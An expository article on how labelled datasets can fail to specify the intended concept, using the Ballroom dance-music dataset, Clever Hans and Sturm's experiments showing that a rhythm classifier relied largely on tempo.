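# Specifying the target concept in machine learning: genre, rhythmic pattern and what a system is actually asked to learn

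## What does a labelled dataset ask a system to learn?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program derives a rule from examples that people have already labelled. If the labels come from a short fixed list, the task is called classification. For example, a program might assign an animal's name to a photograph, "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a genre to a music recording. The people who assemble the examples usually want the program to recognise a particular concept, but the program receives only the examples and their labels, from which it learns a rule that maps inputs to labels. Several very different rules may reproduce the same labels, and researchers who work on music recordings have closely examined this gap between the intended concept and the learned rule.

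### Inputs, labels and the score

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) analyses a system that receives ten seconds of sound as 220,500 numbers, at 22,050 measurements a second. None of those numbers represents a beat or a drum. During training, the program computes an answer for an example, compares it with the stored label, and adjusts its internal settings so that the answer would have been a little closer. It repeats this with more examples, without ever using the meaning of the labels. The result is the learned rule, a function that takes any recording and returns a label.

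A program could do well on its own examples simply by storing them, so researchers hold some back for testing. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) describes the method as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. Accuracy is the share of test items for which the program's answer matches the stored label. Researchers call the stored labels the ground truth, although they are only what somebody once wrote down. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), accuracy on a shared test set has become the dominant way of judging learning systems. On MNIST, an early benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%, and the field regards the problem as essentially solved.

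An accuracy figure should be compared with the score a program could get by guessing. With seven labels, random guessing is right one time in seven, or 14.3%, which is called the chance level. When some labels are more common than others, always giving the most common one scores higher. Of the 206 test recordings that Sturm used, 52 are waltzes, so a program that answers "Waltz" every time scores 25%. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, reported both baselines alongside their results for a set of dance recordings. Random guessing got about 12% right and always choosing the most common label got 16%, while seven trained models got between 66% and 72%.

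Luck does not explain a difference of that size. From scores like these, Sturm and Flexer conclude at most that the models have learned something about the dataset. Sturm considers it the most serious mistake in reading such results to conclude that the models must have learned to hear what the labels name, because this assumes that luck and musical intelligence are the only possible explanations.

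### Tempo, metre and rhythmic pattern

Rhythm in dance music is a concrete concept that helps show what else they might have learned. When people tap a foot along with a dance tune, the taps mark the beat. Tempo is the speed of the beat, measured in beats per minute (BPM), so 120 BPM means two taps a second. Metre is the grouping of beats into bars, usually with a stress on the first beat of each. A waltz has three beats to the bar, and most marches have two or four. A rhythmic pattern, in Sturm's usage, is a combination of metre, relative timing and accents across the instruments that play together.

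The word "relative" matters most in that definition. For example, one pattern fills a bar with three one-beat notes followed by two half-beat notes. At 120 BPM, the notes start at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 seconds. At 60 BPM, they start at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3.5 seconds. Every gap between notes has doubled, but the pattern is the same.

A musician may object that tempo and rhythm belong together. Sturm grants that one can argue this, but answers that researchers separate them in practice, since some who work on rhythmic similarity deliberately build measures that ignore tempo. This answer is fair but limited, because whoever defines the concept can still choose to count tempo as part of a rumba, provided they say so beforehand.

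### Concept, labels and learned rule

Suppose researchers want a system that recognises the rhythmic pattern of the rumba. That pattern is their intended concept. They must turn it into recordings, labels and a score by deciding which recordings to collect, whose judgement to accept on whether a track is a rumba, and what counts as success. This translation is the operationalisation. Training then produces the learned rule.

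Labels may not match the target concept if, for example, they record which dance people perform to a track rather than what the drummer plays. Even when every label is correct, a system can learn a rule that misses the concept. In a collection where every track marked "Rumba" has the rumba pattern and no other track does, the rumbas may also be slower than all the other tracks. A rule that measures only speed would then reproduce every label.

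Tempo is then a confound, a property that varies with the label and so lets a system get right answers without learning the intended concept. Sturm and Flexer explain confounding with a medical trial that compares two blood pressure drugs by giving one to young patients and the other to elderly ones. Even careful measurements cannot separate the effect of the drug from the effect of age, because each age group received only one of the drugs.

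### Why accuracy cannot settle it

Let c₁ be the rule that labels a recording by its rhythmic pattern, and c₂ the rule that labels it by its tempo. The data source is whatever process supplies the recordings, such as a website with its own habits of selection. Let d be the share of recordings from that source to which c₁ and c₂ give different labels.

If d is zero, the two rules give the same answer on every test item. They therefore have the same accuracy and the same score on any other measure computed only from answers and labels.

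If d is above zero, the rules still earn exactly the same credit on the share 1 − d where they agree. Only the rest can separate them, and the widest separation arises when one rule is right on all of it and the other wrong on all of it. Hence

|accuracy(c₁) − accuracy(c₂)| ≤ d.

This bound holds for the source as a whole. A test set is a finite sample from it, and may contain none of the recordings on which the rules differ. One recording drawn at random misses the disagreement with probability 1 − d, so n recordings drawn independently all miss it with probability

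(1 − d)ⁿ.

If d = 1%, the probability that a test set of 206 recordings, the size of Sturm's, contains no recording on which the rhythm rule and the tempo rule disagree is 0.99²⁰⁶, or about one in eight. On average, such a test set would contain two. Two recordings is a small difference compared with sampling variation, which typically changes the measured accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time by about two percentage points, or four recordings.

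| Share of recordings on which the rules differ (d) | Chance that 206 test items show no difference | Chance that 2,060 test items show no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 13% |
| 1% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |

More data help in every row except the top one, where the confound is perfect. There, a larger test set from the same source only measures the shared accuracy of the two rules more precisely. Sturm and Flexer tested models trained on recordings from one dance-music website on 3,484 recordings that other researchers had downloaded from the same website more than a decade later. Accuracy was between 62% and 68%, still far above chance. Whatever the models had learned carried over to the newer recordings, but the test did not show whether it had anything to do with rhythm.

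In practice, an evaluator also has less information than the calculation assumes. They have one trained system and its score, not two rules whose answers they can compare. The rhythm rule exists only in the minds of the dataset's creators, so a recording on which the system departs from it looks like any other error.

*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an online textbook, sets out the classic result that a learner which always picks a rule consistent with its randomly chosen examples can get arbitrarily close to the correct concept. Closeness is measured by the rule's error, which is the probability of drawing an item that it labels wrongly, and the theorem assumes that training and test items come from the same distribution. A tempo rule that reproduces every label of that distribution has an error of zero, so by this measure it is the correct concept. The theorem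 is sound, but it guarantees only agreement with labels from a source.

A higher score can also go to a system that has learned the wrong rule. Sturm imagines a system that has learned the rhythmic pattern of the waltz, recognises every waltz by it, and guesses among six other dances. Its hit rate, averaged over the seven labels, would be about 28.5%. That is twice the chance level but far below the score of a competitor that exploits tempo, so its makers would probably discard it, even though it is the only one of the two that recognises any dance by its rhythmic pattern.

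When more than one rule fits the labels, the learning procedure determines which one the system learns. Engineers make part of this choice before training starts, when they decide how to summarise the input. The system that Sturm examined reduces a recording to a profile of how strongly its sound repeats at intervals of up to four seconds, which discards most of what distinguishes one instrument from another. It therefore could not learn a rule about instruments, but it could easily learn one about speed. The choice also depends on accidents, such as the random settings from which training begins. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses the number of ways to fit the same data and yet predict differently elsewhere to gauge how far arbitrary factors decide the outcome. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models could differ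 in this way in fields from medical imaging to language. None of these factors favours the rule the creators had in mind, though the system may learn it if it happens to be the easier one to fit.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, showed how convincing a confound can be. His owner, a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him for about four years using wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. By 1904 Hans was tapping out answers with his right forefoot for daily visitors. He counted people and umbrellas, added two fifths and a half, named the date of the coming Friday, and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. Von Osten charged no admission, and deliberate signalling was hard to believe because Hans also answered strangers when his master was away. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that they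 had found no tricks.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes the experiments he conducted that autumn with the psychologist Carl Stumpf. He kept the questions the same and changed who knew the answers. In one test, Hans had to tap the number shown to him on a card. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner also knew the number, but only 8% of 49 when nobody present knew it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When the men repeated each problem knowing the sum, he got 29 of 31 right. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or sulkiness in the horse could not explain the difference.

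Hans's admirers still argued that he noticed when a questioner did not know the answer and lost respect for him. The card trials alone do not refute this or show what Hans was using. To find out, Pfungst tested the senses in turn, beginning with sight. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when the questioner was in view and 6% of 35 when the questioner was out of view.

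Pfungst found the visual cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people lean forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap when they did. When he reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. None of the questioners knew they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for three plus four, kept still until 14, and Hans tapped 14. All 26 trials of this kind had the same result. Hans gave the wrong answer even though the questioner knew the right one, which rules out the story about lost respect.

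Pfungst's account of how the horse learned this is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, since the lessons were long over. The pins, balls and spoken numbers varied from one exercise to the next. Only the teacher's movement as he straightened up at the right count stayed constant, and Hans got bread whenever he stopped at it. Von Osten was therefore rewarding Hans for stopping at a movement of the head, though he believed he was rewarding arithmetic. A horse that could do arithmetic would have earned the same rewards. Hans's mistakes did not reveal the difference either. Answers that were one too high or too low looked like miscounts, and he failed more often with large numbers, as a child might. Both patterns came from the questioner, who moved a moment early or late, or whose concentration flagged on a long count.

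In von Osten's courtyard, "work out the sum" and "stop when the head goes up" gave the same answer to practically every question, so d was close to zero. More exhibitions of the same kind would have produced more correct answers without showing which rule the horse was following. Sturm and Flexer point out that counting correct answers is no use, however many questions one asks, without attention to how each question is put. When nobody present knew the answer to the sum, the two rules gave different answers to nearly every question.

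Sturm takes the term "horse" from this case and uses it for a system that appears to solve a particular problem but does not. A system is a "horse" only with respect to that problem, and it may be good at a different one. Hans was excellent at reading posture, and a program that sorts dance records by speed may do that very well.

### What a measurement supports

Pfungst's blinders and deliberate nods were interventions that each changed one property of the situation to test whether the answer depended on it. Recordings can be tested in a similar way by time-stretching, which makes them longer or shorter without altering their pitch. This changes the tempo but keeps the rhythmic pattern, so a system that follows the pattern should keep its answer, while one that follows tempo should change its answer once the tempo has changed enough. The stretched recordings supply cases missing from the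 original data, in which tempo and pattern suggest different labels.

An intervention works only if somebody has guessed which property to alter. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf admits that he had expected some kind of nasal whisper. He could not believe that a horse would see movements that an experienced circus manager missed. If the team had tested only hearing, Hans would have kept his reputation. An intervention that leaves the answers unchanged rules out one suspected confound but gives little evidence about the others.

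The underlying question is one of construct validity, which is whether a measurement supports conclusions about the concept it is supposed to measure. Sturm and Flexer use the example of a doctor's cuff, which presses on the arm from outside. Its reading supports a conclusion about blood pressure because the physics of liquids in closed vessels connects the two. They insist that validity belongs to conclusions and never to an experiment as such. The same 70% accuracy can support the claim that a system reproduces a website's labels far better than chance without supporting the claim that it recognises rhythm.

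The connection between accuracy and rhythm depends on an explicit assumption rather than on physics. The assumption is that perceiving the rhythm is the only way to arrive at the labels. Anyone who has the recordings can test this without training a sophisticated system, by looking for another way to get the labels right.

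## Which tasks does the Ballroom dataset pose?

Sturm's recordings come from the Ballroom dataset, which he searched for other ways to get the labels right. It holds 698 excerpts of about half a minute, each labelled with the name of a dance. In *Towards Characterisation of Music via Rhythmic Patterns*, Dixon, Gouyon and Widmer (2004) report taking the opening of each piece from a ballroom dancing website, and list 111 cha chas, 110 waltzes, 98 rumbas, 86 sambas, 86 tangos, 82 quicksteps, 65 Viennese waltzes and 60 jives. *Evaluating rhythmic descriptors for musical genre classification*, by Gouyon, Dixon and colleagues, lists 111 waltzes and 97 rumbas among the same 698 excerpts, so one recording may have been relabelled between the two papers.

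The researchers chose dance music because reliably labelled music was scarce and listeners largely agree about ballroom dances, while most musical categories have fuzzy edges. Gouyon and colleagues concede that no ground truth exists for genres in general, but answer that dancers recognise at once which step fits the music. This is a good reason to trust the labels as a record of which dance people can do to a track. It does not show whether dancers go by the rhythmic pattern, the speed or the sound of the band.

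### What the creators wanted a system to learn

Dixon and colleagues wanted a program to extract the repetitive rhythmic patterns of dance music from audio. They hypothesised that such patterns are "indicative of a genre or small set of possible genres". Sturm quotes this sentence only as far as "a genre", which makes the hypothesis stronger. The full wording allows several dances to share a pattern, and Dixon and colleagues add that patterns are not necessarily unique to one dance style. If two dances share a pattern, even a system that recognises patterns perfectly cannot tell them apart by pattern alone.

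Dixon and colleagues give the example of the cha cha and the rumba. A typical cha cha bar has three one-beat notes followed by two half-beat notes. A typical rumba bar has the same five notes in another order: one beat, half a beat, one beat, one beat, half a beat. Earlier methods counted how often each note length occurs, which gives the same result for both bars, so Dixon and colleagues wanted to keep the order.

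To extract each piece's rhythmic pattern, they found the first bar with a beat-tracking program and corrected the program's mistakes by hand. They then measured the loudness at the same number of points in every bar, however long it lasted, which removes the effect of tempo. Finally, they sorted the piece's bars into four groups by similarity and averaged the largest group to get a curve, which is the rhythmic pattern.

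From this curve alone, their best classifier got 50% of the labels right, against a baseline of 16%. This supports the hypothesis as they worded it, but of the 65 Viennese waltzes, the classifier recognised 23 and labelled 30 as ordinary waltzes. Dixon and colleagues had expected this confusion, because the two dances have the same metre and often the same patterns and instruments. Tempo clearly separates them, but the curve leaves it out. By the creators' own account, then, the rhythmic pattern is often not enough to tell two of the eight labels apart. Sturm merged these two, so his version of the dataset has seven labels.

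Technical limits explain some of the other errors. The method looks for peaks in loudness, and many waltzes have little percussion, so some of their curves showed no regularity. The 50% figure alone does not separate errors caused by poor extraction from errors caused by dances that share a pattern.

### One set of labels under several names

Dixon and colleagues call the labels both "genre" and "dance style", and once put one term in brackets after the other. Other researchers used the same labels but described the task in different ways.

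In October 2004, the music information retrieval conference ISMIR held a contest with separate categories for genre and rhythm classification. The rhythm category used the Ballroom dataset. TU Vienna's *Music Classification* describes the task as recognising the rhythm of ballroom dance music, with 488 excerpts for training and 210 for testing. The only team to enter scored 82%. At the same conference, Dixon and colleagues described their results on the same recordings as genre classification.

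Peeters (2005) titles his paper *Rhythm Classification Using Spectral Rhythm Patterns* but describes his experiment as music genre classification. He chose Ballroom because he saw a close link between rhythm and genre. Jensen, Christensen and Jensen treat the labels as rhythmic styles in *A Tempo-Insensitive Representation of Rhythmic Patterns*. Lidy and Rauber (2005), in *Evaluation of Feature Extractors and Psycho-Acoustic Transformations for Music Genre Classification*, describe the task most loosely, as sorting "music documents into a predetermined list of classes". Sturm observes that this description allows a system to sort them by any means.

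How the task is described determines how to interpret a good score. Tempo is a confound if the task is to recognise rhythmic patterns, but it is a legitimate cue if the task is to say which dance fits a track, since nobody can dance a slow waltz to music at twice the speed.

### Four ways to reproduce the labels

By 2016, Sturm had found Ballroom in at least 24 publications. Twenty of them evaluated systems by comparing their outputs with the dataset's labels, and reported best accuracies of 67% to 96%. Sturm listened to the recordings and analysed their properties to see what could produce such scores. He identified four ways to reproduce the labels.

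One task, the one the dataset's creators intended, is to identify each dance by its rhythm. Sturm confirmed that the dances have characteristic rhythms. In many cha chas, a cowbell marks every beat while a guiro, a scraped gourd, sounds on the first and third. All the waltzes keep to their usual metre. But dance and rhythm are less closely linked than the notation suggests. The typical cha cha pattern is often hard to hear through the other instruments, and Sturm also found it in many tangos. The two dances differ mainly in their instruments, their accents and the syncopated accompaniment, which stresses points between the beats.

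A system could also reproduce the labels by recognising instruments, with no information about rhythm. Sturm heard the bandoneon, a relative of the accordion, only in tangos. Only the sambas have the cuica, a Brazilian drum that squeaks when the player rubs a stick inside it. Jives and quicksteps often share brass and tom-toms, but the quicksteps also have woodwinds. Rumbas and waltzes both feature string orchestras, and the rumbas add chimes and conga drums.

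Sturm argued this from listening and did not build such a system, but a result from Lidy and Rauber suggests how well one might do. They divided the sound into 24 frequency bands and computed seven statistics for each, such as the mean and variance of the loudness. Shuffling the moments within a segment of sound would not change these statistics, so they contain no information about rhythmic pattern or tempo. They still gave about 55% accuracy, slightly more than Dixon and colleagues got from rhythmic patterns. That small difference means little because the two studies used different learning methods. But 55% is far above the 16% baseline, and this seems at odds with Lidy and Rauber's remark that telling ballroom dances apart relies "heavily, if not exclusively, on rhythmic structure".

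Tempo is the third way, and researchers have measured it most closely. Gouyon and colleagues gave a program only the tempo the website listed for each excerpt. The program assigned each test excerpt the label of the training excerpt with the nearest tempo, and it labelled 82.3% correctly. They also trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the tempo, which got 78.6% right with only nine possible outcomes. The tree labels an excerpt waltz below 91 BPM, tango between 124 and 141, jive between 141 and 176, and quickstep above 180.

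For the last way, Sturm kept only the average and variance of each ten-second segment's repetition profile and the number of times the profile crosses 0.5. A nearest-neighbour program that took a majority vote over the segments of each recording got more than 70% of the labels right. Sturm does not know what task this program performs. The number of crossings may partly measure tempo, since a faster beat can produce more peaks in the profile, but neither the average nor the variance corresponds to anything a musician would name.

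### Where the tempo confound comes from

Ballroom dancing is a competitive sport, and its governing body, the World Sport Dance Federation, limits the music for each dance to a narrow range of bars per minute. Sturm reproduces the limits as of 2014. Multiplying by the number of beats in a bar gives the tempo in BPM. For example, a tango has 31 to 33 bars per minute with four beats each, or 124 to 132 BPM. The right-hand column shows the tempos Dixon and colleagues measured for the slowest and fastest excerpts of each dance. They counted the samba in half-beats, so the table gives half their figures for that dance.

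| Dance | Competition rule (BPM) | Excerpts in Ballroom (BPM) |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz | 84–90 | 78–106 |
| Samba | 100–104 | 69–124 |
| Rumba | 100–108 | 73–145 |
| Cha cha | 120–128 | 92–137 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 112–135 |
| Jive | 168–176 | 124–182 |
| Viennese waltz | 174–180 | 168–186 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | 189–216 |

The tempo ranges in the rules mostly separate the dances. Only three pairs overlap: samba with rumba, cha cha with tango, and, by two beats per minute, jive with Viennese waltz. The errors of the tempo-only program fit these overlaps well. Gouyon and colleagues found the most confusion between rumba and samba and between tango and cha cha, and the program labelled 17 of the 97 rumbas as sambas.

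Competition rules could have shaped the dataset through the selection of recordings on the website. Marchand and Peeters (2016), in *The Extended Ballroom Dataset*, report that the website sells CDs and provides music for people learning the dances. These customers need recordings at the speed they practise, so the website probably stocks mostly those. This explanation is likely but undocumented, and the table shows that some recordings break the rules. Sturm adds that the rules serve to balance skill and difficulty in competitions. They are not based on surveys of how musicians play, and they do not tell anyone how to compose a rumba. The link between label and tempo may therefore be much weaker in rumbas from another source.

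Ballroom's creators knew about the link between tempo and dance and used it. In *Dance Music Classification*, Gouyon and Dixon (2004) assume that each dance has a very limited set of tempi, citing instruction books and dance websites. Their system first estimates the tempo, then passes the recording to a specialist classifier for the two or three dances that are plausible at that tempo. This design is sensible if the aim is to name the dance. The role of tempo was already known when Sturm later objected to the conclusion that people draw from a high score on Ballroom.

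### What the early accuracies show

Most of these studies estimated accuracy by tenfold cross-validation. The researchers split the excerpts into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. Several ran their programs both with and without the annotated tempo, which the website supplied or a person had measured.

| Study and input | Without annotated tempo | With annotated tempo |
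|---|---|---|
| Gouyon and colleagues, tempo only | 51.7% (estimated by program) | 82.3% |
| Gouyon and Dixon, specialists chosen by tempo | 67.6% (estimated by program) | 82.1% |
| Gouyon and colleagues, 15 rhythm measures | 79% | 90.1% |
| Peeters, 18 rhythm measures | 80.8% | 90.4% |
| Dixon and colleagues, all measures | 85.7% | 96.0% |

Jensen and colleagues, citing Gouyon's doctoral thesis, give the figures for tempo alone as 82% with the correct tempo and 53% with the estimated tempo. The conference paper by Gouyon and colleagues gives 51.7% or 52.5% for the estimated tempo, depending on the learning method. The 30-point drop reflects errors in estimating tempo and does not make tempo itself less informative about the labels. The beat-tracking program often found twice or half the correct speed, which placed recordings among the wrong dances. Gouyon and Dixon allowed for such errors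 and recovered part of the loss. Even so, the estimated tempo sent 170 of the 698 excerpts to a specialist classifier whose options did not include the right dance.

The annotated tempo may also give a program more information than the speed, because an annotator has to choose which pulse counts as the beat, and one who knows that a track is a quickstep will count it as dancers do. Sturm showed how much this choice matters by doubling the annotated tempi of the cha chas, rumbas and slow waltzes and halving those of the jives, quicksteps and sambas. Under the competition rules, these changes put sambas at 50 to 52 BPM, jives at 84 to 88, quicksteps at 100 to 104, tangos at 124 to 132, both kinds of waltz at 168 to 180, rumbas at 200 to 216 and cha chas at 240 to 256, so the seven labels no longer overlap. With the adjusted tempi, a nearest-neighbour program reproduced about as many labels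 as the deep learning system that Sturm was examining. The adjustment requires knowing the dance in advance, so this is not a working classifier, but it shows that a system which counts some dances fast and others slowly needs little else to reproduce the labels.

In the last three rows, adding the annotated tempo raises accuracy by about ten percentage points, so the labels depend on speed in a way that the other measures had not fully captured. Gouyon and colleagues improved accuracy only with the annotated tempo. When they added the estimated tempo to their 15 measures instead, accuracy was 78.9%, no better than with the measures alone.

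Dixon and colleagues also tested how much their rhythmic patterns added to the other measures. Adding the patterns to tempo and all the older measures raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.0%, or by about six recordings. Without the tempo measures, the patterns raised it from 82.2% to 85.7%. (Their text gives the last figure as 84%, but their detailed results give 85.7%.) These small gains do not prove that rhythm is unimportant, because the older measures describe rhythm too. But the 96% is weak evidence for the value of rhythmic patterns, since a program without them scored almost as well.

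The scores in the middle column need care, because a system without the annotated tempo can still get information about tempo from its other inputs. The 15 measures that Gouyon and colleagues used summarise the gaps between notes in seconds, and faster music has shorter gaps. Gouyon and colleagues believed that some of these measures reflect the pace of the music. The 85.7% of Dixon and colleagues rests partly on measures of the same kind, so it is not the score of a system that ignores tempo.

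Peeters came closer to separating rhythm from tempo. He measured how strongly the music repeats at various rates and divided each rate by the annotated tempo, so that a piece has the same description at any speed. These descriptions gave 80.8%, and tempo alone gave 78%. His result is the best evidence in these early papers that Ballroom contains rhythmic information and that a program can learn most of the labels from it. For instance, the samba was the only dance with a clear component at four times the beat rate, and only the two waltzes had one at a third of the beat rate.

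This makes the accuracies harder to interpret. Relative timing without tempo gives about 81% on Ballroom, and tempo without relative timing gives about 82%. The contest entry that won the rhythm category also scored 82%, and we can't tell from that score which kind of information it used. A score well above 82% rules out the simplest tempo rule, which gets about 124 of the 698 excerpts wrong, but not tempo combined with something small, such as a cue for when to count at double speed.

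### Extended Ballroom

Marchand and Peeters returned to the website in 2016 because the original dataset was small and had poor sound quality. They downloaded every available excerpt, together with its tempo, dance label, artist, title and album. The result, Extended Ballroom, has 4,180 tracks and 13 labels. Only 343 of the original tracks reappear, because the website had stopped selling many of the albums. The eight original labels account for 3,485 tracks, within one track of the size of the newer collection on which Sturm and Flexer tested their models. Foxtrot adds 507, and four small classes (paso doble, salsa, slow waltz and West Coast swing) have between 23 and 65 tracks each.

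Marchand and Peeters call the labels rhythm classes because, they say, these genres are closely related to rhythmic patterns. They don't define the classes, and neither does the website the labels came from, so they describe the definition as "based on usage" among people learning to dance. Extended Ballroom has 529 tracks under "Waltz" and 65 under "Slowwaltz", although the 2004 papers use both names for the same dance. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether a system that confuses the two has made a mistake.

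They acknowledge that they do not know how the website made its annotations. In support of the labels, they report that researchers had used them for more than ten years without strong criticism, and that they themselves noticed no errors in the excerpts they heard while building the dataset. Their listening is some evidence that the dance names are right. The long use is weaker evidence, because most of those researchers took the labels as given and measured how well a program's output matched them. Neither helps establish whether the labels stand for rhythmic patterns.

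One clear improvement in the larger dataset is its list of repeated music. Marchand and Peeters found 248 exact repetitions, 16 cases of the same track starting at a different moment, 12 karaoke versions and 257 other versions of the same piece. With this list, an evaluator can keep copies of one recording out of both the training set and the test set. The different versions are also useful because they often vary the tempo and instruments of the same song. The labels were only slightly harder to reproduce with six times as many tracks from the same shop: the best system they cite reached 94.9% on Extended Ballroom, averaged over the classes, against 96.0% on the original.

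## How do we know that a system learned tempo and not rhythm?

A program can reproduce about four in five of Ballroom's labels from relative timing without tempo, or from tempo without relative timing. Finding out which one a system uses requires taking it apart and experimenting on it. Sturm chose a method by Aggelos Pikrakis of the University of Piraeus that had done well in MIREX, an annual evaluation of music analysis programs. In 2013, systems built with his method reproduced the most labels, 77.6%, in the Latin genre task. The recordings for that task are not public, so Sturm trained and tested the method on Ballroom. The system labelled 190 of the 206 test recordings correctly (92%).

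Pikrakis presented his method as a way of modelling rhythm. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Rhythm Modelling with Applications*, he calls the description his program computes from the sound a "rhythmic signature". From his tests on Ballroom, he concludes that deep networks can tell genres apart by these signatures.

### From sound to label

The system cuts each recording into overlapping ten-second segments that start one second apart. Every five milliseconds, it summarises the sound in 13 numbers, which describe roughly how the energy is spread between low and high frequencies. It then compares each segment with copies of itself, shifted by 800 different delays of up to four seconds. A segment and its copy are very similar when the delay matches an interval at which the music repeats. The system converts the results into a profile of 800 numbers between 0 and 1, with values near 1 for the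 delays at which the sound repeats most clearly.

One of Sturm's examples is a waltz at about 180 BPM, so a beat lasts a third of a second and a three-beat bar lasts one second. The waltz's profile repeats about every 0.33 seconds, and the first three of its highest peaks are about a second apart. The profile can therefore contain information about both tempo and metre.

A deep neural network turns the profile into a label. Each of its six layers multiplies the numbers from the layer before by adjustable weights, adds them up and squeezes the sums into a fixed range. The training procedure set the network's adjustable numbers, about 2.2 million in all, using the other 492 recordings. The last layer gives a degree of confidence for each of the seven labels. Each segment counts as one vote for the label with the highest confidence, and the majority decides the recording's label. The network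 is larger than it needs to be, since the results stayed the same when Sturm disabled the half of the first layer's 500 units that had the smallest weights.

Sturm knew how the system works, so he could rule out some explanations before he ran any experiments. The 13 numbers don't capture structure in the spectrum finer than about 11 semitones, almost an octave, so the system cannot use melody or harmony. The comparison records how much two moments differ but not in what way, so the system cannot identify a bandoneon or a cuica. The program also ignores everything below 110 Hz and above 4,430 Hz, which can exclude most of the energy of bass drums and cymbals. The system can therefore use only timing within a ten-second window.

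The profile also limits information about timing. Sturm reasons that a one-bar pattern has to occur twice within the four seconds of delays, which requires more than 120 BPM if the bar has four beats. At a typical competition tempo, a bar of rumba lasts about 2.3 seconds, so two bars do not fit. A peak at the length of one bar would still fit, so the profile of a rumba still contains some rhythmic information, though less.

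A more serious problem for a rhythm recogniser is that the profile measures delays in seconds. If a recording is slowed by 5%, a peak at 1 second moves to 1.05 seconds, ten places further along the list of 800 numbers. The network has separate weights for each place, and its design does not treat the two profiles as the same pattern. It could learn that they match from examples of each dance at many tempos, but Ballroom has few such examples.

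### Changing the speed and changing the pitch

In his first experiment, Sturm time-stretched the test recordings and, separately, shifted their pitch without changing their speed. For each of the 190 recordings that the system had labelled correctly, he increased the change in steps of 1% until the label was wrong. For each of the other 16, he did the same until the label was right.

Changing the pitch by up to 16% had little effect, as Sturm had expected from the system's design. Time-stretching by no more than about 5 or 6% could lower accuracy to the chance level of 14.3% or raise it to 100%. A 5% change makes a half-minute excerpt a second and a half longer or shorter.

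The recordings whose labels went from wrong to right mostly moved towards the median tempo of their dance, and those whose labels went from right to wrong moved away from it. The system labelled most of one group of cha chas as tangos after they became only 3.7 BPM faster on average, which put them at the edge of the tempo range that competition rules allow for a cha cha.

Sturm searched for a damaging time stretch for each recording separately, so the experiment shows how easily the system's answers change, not how accurate it would be if somebody slowed the whole collection by 5%. But he searched for damaging pitch changes in the same way, over a wider range, and found little effect.

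The collapse does not prove that the system ignores rhythm. A system that had learned the waltz pattern only as it sounds at 87 BPM would also fail on slower music, because the whole pattern would shift within the profile. To tell this apart from a tempo rule, an experimenter needs sounds that have a speed but no distinctive pattern.

### Pulses without a dance

Sturm made 200 such recordings by repeating a short burst of noise at perfectly regular intervals, at rates from 50 to 260 bursts a minute. The recordings had no accents or instruments, and their relative timing was the same, so a system that classified recordings by rhythmic pattern should have given them all the same label.

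The system's label changed with the rate, and its confidence was high at certain rates. For jive, quickstep and tango, these rates matched the tempos of the training recordings with that label. For samba they matched half the tempo, and for cha cha and rumba they matched double the tempo. Sturm had applied these halvings and doublings, among others, to the annotated tempos by hand, so he suspects that the system combines something like tempo with another cue that determines whether to count fast or slow.

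The system's answers to bursts of noise correspond to the tempos in Ballroom, which would be a strange coincidence if it used only rhythmic patterns. This correspondence matters more than the system's confidence, which means little by itself because the system has to choose one of seven labels and was never trained on sounds like these.

The third experiment added a simple form of metre. Sturm stressed every second, third or fourth burst, either by giving it four times the amplitude or by removing the low frequencies from the others. If the system used metre, it should have chosen the waltz label more often when every third burst was stressed, because the waltz was the only dance in the collection with three beats to the bar. Sturm found no clear sign of this, and most labels stayed the same when the stress pattern changed.

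Moving the stress changed the label of some recordings with the same rate. The system also gave the label "Waltz" at around 80 to 90 BPM, where waltzes are common in the training data, although it had not done so for plain pulses. The result counts against a rule based on metre alone, but the system may still use accents to some extent.

### Turning every cha cha into another dance

Sturm next predicted that he could get any label for any recording by choosing the right tempo, for example "Tango" at 130 BPM. Real recordings with their instruments and rhythms intact are a harder test than noise. When he stretched the test recordings by up to 10% either way, the system gave about 80% of them three to six different labels each. He then looked for tempos at which all the test recordings of a dance got the same label.

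| Tempo after stretching (BPM) | Label from the system | Dances whose test recordings all got this label |
|---|---|---|
| 95–96.5 | Rumba | Cha cha, rumba, tango |
| 129–130.5 | Tango | Cha cha, jive, tango |
| 139.7–143.7 | Waltz | Cha cha, rumba |
| 144.5–147.5 | Samba | Cha cha, jive |
| 155.75–157 | Waltz | Cha cha, tango |
| 229–232 | Cha cha | Jive, quickstep |

Changing the tempo can make the system label all 33 cha chas in the test set as rumbas, tangos, waltzes or sambas, although their relative timing stays the same. This is the most direct evidence that the system relied on something other than rhythmic pattern when it labelled them "Cha cha".

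The full prediction failed, however, because Sturm found no tempo at which every test recording got the same label. Some rows of the table also don't fit a plain tempo rule. According to the tempos that Dixon and colleagues measured, Ballroom has no waltz of either kind between 106 and 168 BPM, and no samba above 124. A program that looked up the nearest tempo would not answer "Waltz" at 142 BPM or "Samba" at 146. Sturm is suitably cautious and writes of a cue "highly related" to the link between tempo and label, which "the system learned tempo" abbreviates.

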